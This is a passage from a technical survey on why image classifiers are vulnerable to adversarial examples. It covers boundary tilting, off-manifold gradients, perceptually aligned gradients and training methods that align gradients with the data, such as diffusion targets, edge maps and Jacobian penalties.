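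Li and colleagues address this by training a similar network to predict the cluster, not just the class. Each unit then learns one cluster centre, and the two-class classifier derived from the network is robust to input changes of order √d. They also construct a fragile network that predicts the clusters correctly, so detailed labels do not guarantee robustness, which depends on which accurate network gradient descent finds.

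To test the idea on images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on the ten original labels resisted L2 attacks on the two-group task better than networks trained on the two merged labels. The same held for MNIST digits grouped into odd and even. But ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so either each class still contains many features that training averages together, or averaging is not the main cause of the networks' fragility.

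### Tilted and dimpled boundaries

The two-weight example is an extreme case of what Tanay and Griffin called *boundary tilting*. A linear classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary while barely affecting accuracy. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the averages of the two classes. In the example with c = 10, this angle starts at 84 degrees.

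Their account has the advantage of not requiring the data to lie in an exactly flat subspace. Suppose the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along another, and the class averages differ only along the higher-variance direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then relabels just 0.2% of normally distributed data but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages, so a classifier can be both accurate and fragile.

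Tanay and Griffin attribute harmful tilting to overfitting. A weakly regularised linear classifier tilts along low-variance directions because this classifies a few more training points correctly. They distinguish this from tilting that improves accuracy on new data, where some fragility may be worth accepting. Leftover initial weights, as in the network of Melamed and colleagues, also cause tilt, but without overfitting. Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so it shows that overfitting could cause tilt in a deep network without establishing that it does.

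*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a similar picture for deep networks. In this account, training first moves the decision boundary very close to the whole image manifold, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is steep, which also means that a tiny perpendicular step crosses the boundary. Such a step looks like noise because it leads away from all natural images, including those of the class that the network now predicts.

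Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks on two- and three-dimensional inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance dropped in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, which fits the model but does not show any dimples. They also split ordinary attacks on real images into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to approximate the manifold. In their examples, the off-manifold part alone almost flipped the label. The on-manifold part barely changed the logits but altered the image meaningfully, for instance by starting to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

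Their three-dimensional pictures are misleading in one respect, because a surface in three dimensions has only one perpendicular direction, while the image manifold has thousands. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the boundary appears far from the data in most random cross-sections, so if it follows the manifold closely, it can do so only along a few of the perpendicular directions.

Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks develop steep perpendicular gradients because these make training easier. The later theorem of Melamed and colleagues also casts doubt on this explanation. In the flat case with a fixed second layer, training cannot change the perpendicular weights, so the steep gradient comes from their initial values.

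### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The main objection to all these off-manifold accounts is that adversarial examples exist on the manifold too. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. For synthetic letters, these inputs were the font and the letter's position, size, slant and rotation. For real images, they trained a separate generator for each class so that an attack would be less likely to turn the image into a genuine member of another class.

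They then varied the number of training images between 250 and 40,000. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks on normally trained networks succeeded about as often as before. So the two kinds of fragility have at least partly different causes, and more data from the same source mainly reduces the on-manifold kind. Adversarial training on on-manifold examples also improved accuracy on new data, although this benefit was smaller on datasets whose manifold was harder to approximate.

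Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggest why on-manifold adversarial examples may be hard to avoid. For a simple synthetic dataset in many dimensions, they prove a bound that links any classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. The bound implies that most points have an error nearby even when the error rate is very low, and the networks they trained came close to it. The result doesn't depend on unused directions or a particular training method, but it may not carry over to photographs.

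For a linear margin and L2 attacks, the gradient's alignment score a, as Bordt and colleagues define it, determines exactly how much fragility the off-manifold accounts can explain. Removing the off-manifold component leaves a gradient a times as long, so the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of 1/a. In the two-weight example, a is 0.1 at the start, so the distance grows tenfold. In a network with a score of 0.3, the distance would grow by a factor of 3.3, and any remaining fragility would be on the manifold. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, noise fills every direction, so there is no off-manifold component to remove.

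Measurements on real images disagree about whether attacks work better along the data manifold or perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues found that attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger changes than attacks restricted to the perpendicular directions, which needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports the opposite, that on-manifold attacks were more successful.

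Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers estimate the manifold. For handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues used the flat space through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours, which they call a crude approximation. Even their learned generators sometimes produced misshapen letters off the true manifold. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder may give the manifold too many dimensions. If the estimated tangent space is too large, some off-manifold attacks count as on-manifold, and if it is too small, the opposite happens.

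Small errors in estimating the direction of the data line also matter when the gradient is nearly perpendicular to it. In the two-weight example, the true alignment score is 0.10. Rotating the estimated line by 6 degrees changes the measured score to 0.20 or almost zero, depending on the direction of rotation. The estimated gain from removing the off-manifold component could therefore be anything from fivefold to practically unlimited.

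## Gradients that resemble the image and their link to robustness

If an off-manifold component in the gradient makes a network fragile, robust training should remove much of that component, and the remaining gradient should look more like a change that could be made to a real image. Researchers observed something like this several years before they could explain it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) first reported that the loss gradients of standard models look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people notice.

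Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used such gradients to generate images, fill in missing regions, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen low-resolution pictures. They needed only one adversarially trained classifier per dataset, and changed each image step by step to raise the score of a chosen class.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, named the property and tested whether it is peculiar to adversarial training. They used *randomised smoothing*, which makes a classifier robust by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

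f̂(x) = E[ f(x + u) ], where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The average changes slowly as the image moves, which gives a certificate against small L2 attacks. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5 and moved images towards a target class, allowing changes of L2 size 40, or about 0.1 per pixel value if spread evenly. This drew recognisable features of the target class with both the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, but added only noise-like patterns with a standard network. It tended to draw scattered parts with less smoothing and a single object with more. The results often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

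Perceptually aligned gradients also appear in networks that label every pixel of an image, as *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct a classifier's training data, and finds that the gradients these attacks follow generally show more recognisable structure in more robust classifiers. Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, use adversarial training and gradient alignment to obtain a classifier whose gradients can correct the output of an image generator.

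Most of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that claims of alignment with human perception rest mainly on visualisations.

### Three phenomena with one name

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term for three different things:

- *Relevance*: the gradient at an image highlights the parts that matter for the class and ignores distractors.
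- *Generation*: following a class's gradient for many steps produces features of that class.
- *Sharp averaged maps*: SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, gives clearer pictures than the plain gradient of a standard model.

Relevance depends on the gradient at a single natural image, whereas generation depends on the gradients along a whole path, most of which may lie far from any natural image. A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the smoothed classifier f̂, so a clear map may be better evidence about f̂ than about the network people use.

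### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain all three phenomena by the gradient's position relative to a manifold. Let f be one output of the network, g its input gradient, u Gaussian noise and u_off the off-manifold component of that noise. A model is *ρ-off-manifold robust* at x if

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ

so that off-manifold noise accounts for at most a fraction ρ of the output's response to noise. It has *ρ-on-manifold aligned gradients* if

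‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ

where g_off is the off-manifold component of the gradient. Their first theorem is that the two conditions coincide as the noise shrinks to zero. The proof is short:

1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u.
2. Gaussian noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so the expected square of g·u is σ²‖g‖².
3. Only the off-manifold part of g responds to u_off, so the expected square of g·u_off is σ²‖g_off‖².
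4. The σ² cancels in the ratio, which leaves ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

In the two-weight classifier with gradient (1, 10) and data on the first axis, both ratios are 100/101, or 0.99. Both are zero once weight decay has removed the second weight. If a is Bordt and colleagues' alignment score, the ratio is 1 − a². For larger noise, the equivalence holds only if the manifold is nearly flat over the distance the noise covers.

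The theorem replaces a question about how gradients look with one about sensitivity, which is easier to measure. It does not explain why robust training should produce either property. A small ρ also does not guarantee robustness, because a classifier that is insensitive to every off-manifold direction has ρ = 0 no matter how close its decision boundary is to the data along the manifold.

### The gradient of the best possible classifier

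The second theorem concerns the *Bayes optimal classifier*, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. When all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

where p(x | i) is the density of images of class i. Srinivas and colleagues argue that each density gradient on the right is tangent to the data manifold, because the densities define that manifold. A weighted sum of tangent vectors is tangent too.

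Srinivas and colleagues then divide the image into a *signal* and a *distractor*. In a task with cats and dogs on varied backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background, if it is independent of the label, is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves nothing that depends on the class. The distractor contributes the same vector d to every density gradient. The probabilities sum to one, so its contribution to the formula is d − Σ_j p(j | x)·d = 0. The gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier therefore lies on the *signal manifold* and is zero on the background. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that people find a gradient perceptually aligned exactly when it lies on this manifold.

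The tangency step requires classes that share a manifold. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, use a synthetic dataset from Gilmer and colleagues in which the theorem fails. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The most robust classifier puts its boundary at radius 1.15, and its gradient points along the radius, perpendicular to both spheres. The gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier is also entirely off-manifold. Class probabilities are undefined where no data occur, so Srinivas and colleagues extend them with a noisy version of the data, and for the spheres these extended probabilities depend only on the distance from the centre.

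Like the spheres, the classes of photographs may lie on disconnected manifolds. If they do, a useful gradient has to point from one manifold towards another.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on real images by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They used a gradient norm penalty, Gaussian noise for randomised smoothing, and adversarial training against L2 attacks, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with 128 internal features to estimate the tangent space at each image. They then changed the images by random steps of fixed size, either inside this space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the networks' outputs changed.

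They also needed a reference for an aligned gradient. The true Bayes optimal gradient is unknown, so they used the gradient of the log-density of images, which a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) provides. If D(x) is the denoised version of a noisy image x, this gradient is (D(x) − x)/σ². They compared it with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure that is based on another network's activations and agrees well with human judgements.

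All the training methods gave the same pattern as the strength of the robustness term rose:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, at first above on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
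| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

On ImageNet, similarity also rose with the robustness of adversarially trained networks. On a version with 64 × 64 pixel images, both similarity and accuracy declined in excessively robust networks.

Their explanation for the rise starts from the gradient norm penalty. The on-manifold and off-manifold components of the gradient are perpendicular, so its squared length is the sum of theirs, and the penalty acts on each separately. The off-manifold component shrinks first, because shrinking it lowers the penalty without making the training images harder to tell apart, as shrinking the on-manifold component would.

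A linear model shows the effect. Take the training points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with targets 1 and −1, start the weights at (1, 1), and minimise the squared error plus λ times the squared gradient length. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the results are:

| λ | On-manifold weight | Off-manifold weight | Alignment score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.0001 |
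| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The heaviest penalty ruins the fit, but the alignment score stays at 1. So the argument explains the rise in similarity and the loss of accuracy, but not the later decline in similarity. That decline probably occurs because, under a very heavy penalty, the network also stops responding to changes within the manifold that carry information about the class, and its gradient loses the detail that made it resemble the reference.

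*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reaches a related conclusion for randomised smoothing by deriving a gradient alignment objective from the loss on noisy images.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal manifold separately. They placed the letter A, which had no bearing on the label, above or below each MNIST digit, then added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard model was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in an adversarially trained model.

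Two details of the measurement affect how much the CIFAR-10 results prove. First, a random gradient would give equal sensitivity to on-manifold and off-manifold changes of the same size. With 128 tangent directions out of 3,072, such a gradient has a ρ of 0.96. So when off-manifold sensitivity drops below on-manifold sensitivity, the gradient is only better aligned with the manifold than a random one, and most of it may still lie off the manifold. Second, the main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of all the logit gradients. Subtracting the average logit from every logit would make this sum zero without changing any probability. However, a further comparison of the predicted class's logit gradient with a class-specific diffusion model showed no qualitative difference.

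*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance level for standard models and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones, which suggests that even very robust networks remain far from matching the data. This overlap is a different quantity from the input gradient, so the result does not contradict the three regimes.

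Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a proxy for the Bayes optimal classifier. The division into signal and distractor also does not suit some datasets. Ordinary MNIST has no distractor, and with many diverse classes the background also carries information about the label. Even an ideal gradient would then highlight the whole image.

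### Training for aligned gradients

All of this runs from robustness to alignment. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training on natural images only, with the loss

cross-entropy + λ · Σ_y [ 1 − cos( ∇z_y(x), t_y(x) ) ]

Here ∇z_y is the gradient of the logit for class y, and t_y is a target direction that should lead from the image towards that class. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so the loss does not directly penalise long gradients.

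They tried four sources of targets. Three were simple differences r − x, where r was one arbitrary training image of class y, the average of all its training images, or the member of a limited sample of that class nearest to x. The fourth came from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − ∇log p(x)

and a diffusion model trained with and without class labels estimates both terms on the right. The target is thus an estimate of the Bayes optimal gradient. It has to come from a moderate noise level, because with little noise the two terms are almost identical and with a lot of noise the result has little to do with the image.

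The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both robust accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, L2 0.5 | Robust, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
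| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Imposing the direction clearly made the networks more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Robustness also grew with λ, the weight of the alignment term. With diffusion targets, L2 robust accuracy was 22.53% at λ = 0.1, 48.34% at 0.5, 50.87% at 1 and 55.39% at 2. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by large targeted attacks, which test generation rather than relevance. The changes these attacks made looked more like the target classes as λ rose.

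The method did better than adversarial training in some settings that are hard for adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 43.53% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 57.80% under L2 attacks, compared with 42.99% for L2 adversarial training. The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with L2 robust accuracy rising from 2.37% to 25.21%.

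A two-dimensional example from the same paper connects these results to off-manifold gradients. The data lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, so the vector from any point to its nearest neighbour in the other class runs along that line. Training the gradient towards this vector directly removes its off-manifold component. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 75.5%, compared with 0% after ordinary training.

### Gradients from a robust teacher

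Chan and colleagues took their target gradients from a robust network. In one experiment, the teacher was an adversarially trained MNIST network with its last layer refitted to CIFAR-10. Refitting alone gave a poor classifier, with 33.4% clean accuracy and 0.12% under 20-step PGD. Yet a student trained to match such a teacher's gradients had 93.6% clean accuracy and 43.5% under the same attack. A network adversarially trained from scratch had 45.9% under that attack.

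That robust figure is probably too high, because the student's accuracy fell from 56.9% under ten PGD steps to 43.5% under twenty and showed no sign of levelling off. The results with a teacher trained on Tiny ImageNet are more convincing. When Chan and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to the teacher's input size, the student's accuracy settled at 43.5% after 50 steps and 43.0% after 100, close to the 45.3% achieved by adversarial training. When a trained layer enlarged the images instead, however, accuracy fell from 44.5% after ten steps to 18.7% after 100.

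The second network, which the student had to fool, contributed more than the penalty on the squared difference between the gradients. On CIFAR-100, the two together gave 21.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 16.0% without the penalty and 3.9% without the second network. Neither isolates the direction of the teacher's gradients, because both can also respond to their length and smoothness.

### Edges as a target

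Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much simpler target that needs no other network. They measured edge strength at each pixel as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, they correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the saliency map. The saliency value at a pixel is the largest absolute derivative of the target class's logit among the pixel's three colour values. The correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin-B and +0.56 for robust ones, whether trained adversarially or with a gradient norm penalty. The gradient therefore tends to be strongest at edges in the robust models but in flat regions in the standard one.

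To test whether this is only a by-product of robustness, they trained a Swin-B on natural images with a cosine loss between a logit gradient and the image's edge map. At each step they chose the logit's class at random, favouring classes that the network considered likely. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.16% under the same attack for adversarial training. A target with no class information therefore gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, on a dataset where earlier alignment methods had no comparable success.

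However, networks with stronger edge alignment were not always more robust. The edge-trained network's saliency map correlated with edge strength at +0.61, higher than the map of either of the two more robust networks.

Two variants of the method failed. Training the loss gradient to match the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Training the saliency map to match them succeeded, and the maps looked like the image, but the network was not robust. A saliency map contains only the gradient's absolute values, and the network had learned a gradient whose sign switched rapidly from place to place. So a recognisable saliency map is not enough to make a network robust.

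### Direction, length or smoothness?

Ganz and colleagues present their loss as an alternative to penalising the gradient's length. For a linear classifier, however, direction and length are hard to separate. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues prove this relation for two correctly classified points x₀ and x₁ of opposite classes:

distance(x₀) + distance(x₁) = ‖x₁ − x₀‖ · cos(g, x₁ − x₀)

where g is the gradient of the score in favour of x₁'s class. Adding the two first-order distances gives g·(x₁ − x₀)/‖g‖, which is the right-hand side. The length of g cancels, so direction alone fixes the total distance.

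But turning the gradient towards the other class also shortens it relative to the margin. Changing the weights of the two-weight classifier from (1, 10) to (1, 0) aligns the gradient with the data, leaves the score at both training points unchanged and cuts the gradient's length from 10.05 to 1. It is therefore correct to describe the gain in robustness as an effect of either direction or length. In a deep network, the relation holds only if the gradient stays the same up to the boundary, which makes smoothness the more interesting alternative explanation.

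Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested the relation by penalising only the gradient's direction during training. The target was the direction of the shortest change that moves an image into the other class. They knew this change exactly for the spheres and estimated it with a generator for MNIST digits (3 against 5) and for chest X-rays with and without a lung disease. They measured robustness as the size of the L2 attack that reduces accuracy to 50%.

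| Data | Training | Average cosine with the target | L2 attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Standard | 0.66 | 0.099 |
| Spheres | Direction penalty | 0.89 | 0.133 |
| Spheres | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.126 |
| MNIST, 3 or 5 | Standard | 0.17 | 2.23 |
| MNIST, 3 or 5 | Direction penalty | 0.68 | 3.88 |
| MNIST, 3 or 5 | Adversarial | 0.35 | 4.20 |
| Chest X-rays | Standard | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | Direction penalty | 0.16 | 2.91 |
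| Chest X-rays | Adversarial | 0.08 | 4.97 |

On the spheres, the formula predicts a distance of 0.15 times the cosine, and all three networks come within 2% of it. On the real images, the penalty increased robustness, but adversarial training increased it more, with about half the alignment. The gradient's direction at the data points therefore does not determine robustness in these networks. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training also helps in other ways, such as making the network more linear around each image.

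The direction of the logit gradients also cannot determine robustness in general, because adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that function's gradient at every training image is a very large multiple of the image's edge map, all the logit gradients of a fragile network will point almost exactly along the edges at those images, but every adversarial example will remain. The edge-trained Swin-B became robust, so it cannot have matched the edges through a shared function alone, but it may have done so in part. Its loss gradient, which a shared function cannot affect, has a correlation of only +0.39 with edge strength, compared with +0.57 in the other robust models. Diffusion targets do not allow this shortcut because they differ from class to class.

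Smoothness could explain much of what remains. The target r − x barely changes direction when x moves by the size of an attack, so a network whose gradient matches it across many images would tend to have a steady gradient. The failed saliency variant also suggests this, since its gradients had the right magnitudes in the right places but were not smooth. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured gradient length and curvature for their standard, penalised and adversarially trained networks, but not for the edge-trained one.

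A better control would keep the cosine loss but give each image a target with the wrong content and the same smoothness, such as the edge map of a different image. If robust accuracy remained high, resemblance to the image could not be the cause. A second comparison would use a network trained with penalties on gradient length and curvature. The penalties would be tuned until this network matched the aligned one in its ratio of margin to margin-gradient length and in its curvature within the attack limit. If the aligned network were still more robust, that would be evidence that gradient direction itself contributes to robustness.

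The one-image targets of Ganz and colleagues partly provide the first control. Each target is a single arbitrary photograph minus the current image. It looks like two faint pictures superimposed and is a poor guide to how to turn a particular cat into a dog. These targets still gave 46.63% robust accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 55.39% for the much more realistic diffusion targets. The difference was larger under L-infinity attacks, at 13.50% against 23.97%, so the quality of the target seems to matter, but a large part of the L2 robustness does not depend on it.

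## Gradients parallel to the input

The image itself is an even simpler target than an edge map. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proposed that robust networks have recognisable gradients because robustness turns the gradient towards the input, which is exactly true for one kind of classifier.

Take a linear two-class classifier without a bias, so that its margin at x is g·x. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, which is exact for a linear classifier, gives the L2 distance to the boundary:

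distance = g·x / ‖g‖ = ‖x‖ · cos(g, x)

This is the length of the input's projection onto the gradient's direction. It reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, when the gradient is parallel to the input. No classifier of this kind can exceed this value, because the all-zero image, at distance ‖x‖ from the input, always lies on its boundary.

In the two-pixel model, the margin gradient at (0.8, 0.4) is (3, −4), and its cosine with the image is only 0.18. It splits into a part along the image, (0.8, 0.4), and a perpendicular part, (2.2, −4.4). The perpendicular part adds nothing to the margin at this image but makes the gradient 5.6 times longer. Removing it would leave the margin at 0.8 and increase the distance to the boundary from 0.16 to 0.89.

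The relation partly extends to ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every logit, so each logit equals the dot product of its gradient and the input. The first-order distance to the boundary therefore equals the projection of the input onto the margin gradient.

### How biases and nonlinearity weaken the link

With biases, a logit becomes

z(x) = ∇z(x)·x + β(x)

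where β adds up every bias in the network multiplied by the logit's derivative with respect to that bias. Within a linear region, β is constant. If β now stands for the difference between the two competing logits' terms, the first-order distance is at most the projection plus |β|/‖g‖. The projection can therefore be a poor guide when β is large.

The size of β depends on where the origin lies, which preprocessing determines. If we subtract 0.5 from both pixels in the two-pixel model and adjust the biases so that no label changes, the image becomes (0.3, −0.1). Its cosine with the unchanged gradient rises from 0.18 to 0.82, but the distance to the boundary is still 0.16. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on shifts, normalisation and colour space, so its values are comparable only between networks that receive images in the same form.

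They tested the relation on 16 MNIST networks and on ImageNet networks fine-tuned from a ResNet-50, all trained with a squared gradient norm penalty at many strengths. On both datasets, the median projection rose with the median distance to the boundary, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off. For individual images, the projection predicted the first-order distance well on MNIST but showed no visible correlation with it on ImageNet.

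The first-order distance closely tracked the size of the smallest successful attack on both datasets, even though the linear region around an image rarely extends as far as the boundary. On ImageNet, the problem came from the other terms. The typical size of g·x was about 40% of the typical margin in the least robust network and almost 100% in the most robust one. The gradient of the predicted logit also had a negative dot product with the image about as often as a positive one. More robust ImageNet networks thus have gradients that are more strongly related to the image, in either direction, but this relation is a poor predictor of which images resist attack.

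Etmann and colleagues suggested training the gradient g to align with the input x by penalising ‖x‖²‖g‖² − (g·x)², but warned that this might work simply by shortening the gradient. The warning is justified, because the penalty equals ‖x‖² times the squared length of the part of g perpendicular to x, and in high dimensions that part is usually most of the gradient.

### Normal alignment

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, apply the idea to every logit at once. A classifier is *normal-aligned* if its Jacobian at each training point x has the form

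J(x) = c xᵀ

where c is a vector with one number per class. Every row is then a multiple of x, and the matrix has rank one. Near x, the logits respond only to changes along x itself. They compare this to a matched filter in radar, which detects a known signal by multiplying the incoming one by a template of the same shape.

They call a dataset *sparse* relative to a family of classifiers if some normal-aligned members of the family allow the loss at each training point to change without affecting the loss at any other. Sparse here means the points are isolated, not that they contain many zeros. Examples are small datasets and discrete problems such as modular addition (addition that wraps round after a fixed number, as on a clock).

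Let b be the offset in the local formula f(x) = Jx + b. Theorem 1 applies to a convex, non-negative, differentiable loss and a sparse dataset. It states that, among classifiers whose squared entries of J and b sum to at most α at every training point, the one with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned.

As in the two-pixel model, any part of a row perpendicular to x uses up some of the permitted length without changing the output at x, so the optimal rows have no perpendicular part. With ten classes and cross-entropy loss, the optimal row for the correct class is 3γx and each of the other nine is −γx/3, for some positive γ. With squared error, only the correct class has a non-zero row.

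Theorem 2 states that this classifier also has the largest local robustness among affine functions that label x correctly and meet a condition on their offsets. For the correct class and any other, the difference in offset divided by the length of the difference in rows must be at most λ. The largest possible L2 distance from x to the boundary is then ‖x‖ + λ. Without offsets it is ‖x‖, as for Etmann and colleagues' linear classifier.

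### What the theorems assume

**A convex loss.** Cross-entropy and squared error are convex in the entries of the Jacobian J but not in the weights of a deep network, so gradient descent need not reach the optimum. Even at the optimum, the gradients are only guaranteed to be parallel to the input if the norm of J has reached its limit. Increasing the norm can always reduce cross-entropy, but squared error can reach zero below the limit, which leaves room for J to have a component perpendicular to the input.

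A linear classifier cannot treat the losses at different training points as independent, because it has the same Jacobian at every point. In the two-pixel model, the perpendicular part of the gradient adds nothing to the margin at one image but is needed to tell the classes apart. Removing it changes the margin to 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, which puts every image that isn't completely black in class A.

A ReLU network can give each training point its own Jacobian. Walker and colleagues construct such a network for training points of length 1, with one hidden unit per point. Each unit has its point as its weight vector and a bias that keeps it off at every other training point. The network is perfectly normal-aligned at the training points, whatever the labels, but for any new input that is not very close to a training point, every unit is off and all the logits are equal. Normal alignment at the training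 points is therefore not sufficient for generalisation.

The same network shows that having a gradient parallel to the input is not sufficient for robustness either. If a training point's cosine with its nearest neighbour is 0.9, its unit switches off after a step of 0.05 towards the origin, and the classifier no longer prefers any class. The step is short because the offset counts against the correct class. Theorem 2 requires the offset to favour the correct class and be as large as λ allows. The classifier from Theorem 1 has a ratio of 1/‖x‖, so it attains the maximum only if λ = 1/‖x‖.

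**A non-zero Jacobian.** Without the limit λ, a constant function that always returns the correct label for x would be optimal, since no attack can change its output. Walker and colleagues argue that training excludes this case because weight decay keeps the offsets small, so a large margin has to come from the Jacobian. They trained networks adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images with an added Jacobian penalty, and the Jacobians vanished only when the penalty was so heavy that accuracy collapsed. This supports the premise of a non-zero Jacobian for such networks, but the premise excludes the ideal robust classifier that Hein and Andriushchenko describe, which is nearly flat around the data.

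**Robustness on one affine piece.** Theorem 2 extends the formula at x to the whole input space and measures the distance to the boundary of that extension. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has length 27.7, and no real classifier could be robust at that distance. For comparison, a typical attack limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. Two images of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are only 0.45 apart, so if their labels differ, at least one lies within 0.23 of a boundary, although the theorem allows both a distance of 1.

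### Centroids and the Jacobian penalty

A full Jacobian takes a lot of computation, so Walker and colleagues also track the sum of its rows, which takes less. In a ReLU network, this vector has a geometric meaning. Each layer divides its input space into cells, as a map can be divided by nearest post office, except that each centre also has a radius that enlarges or shrinks its cell. Combining the layers assigns a *centroid* to every linear region of the network. This centroid equals the row sum and may lie outside its region. A network is *centroid-aligned* if the centroid at each training point is a multiple of that point.

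Every normal-aligned network is centroid-aligned, but the converse is false. For cross-entropy, the measure fails at the optimum of Theorem 1 because the row for the correct class cancels the others, so the centroid is zero.

To produce normal alignment, Walker and colleagues add the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the sum of its squared entries) to the training loss, a method they call GrokAlign. This penalises the gradient norm of the logits instead of the loss. The ordinary loss at x does not penalise the component of the Jacobian perpendicular to x, because that component does not affect f(x). The frozen weights of Melamed and colleagues are similar, but they involve directions perpendicular to the whole dataset instead of a single point. When small Gaussian noise is added to the input, the perpendicular component does affect the logits, and their average squared change, divided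 by the noise variance, is the squared Frobenius norm.

The penalty also shrinks the parallel component, but the ordinary loss counteracts this because a smaller parallel component would reduce the margin. One extra backward pass from a random combination of the logits gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty. On MNIST, this penalty produced more alignment than one on the perpendicular component alone.

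### Faster grokking

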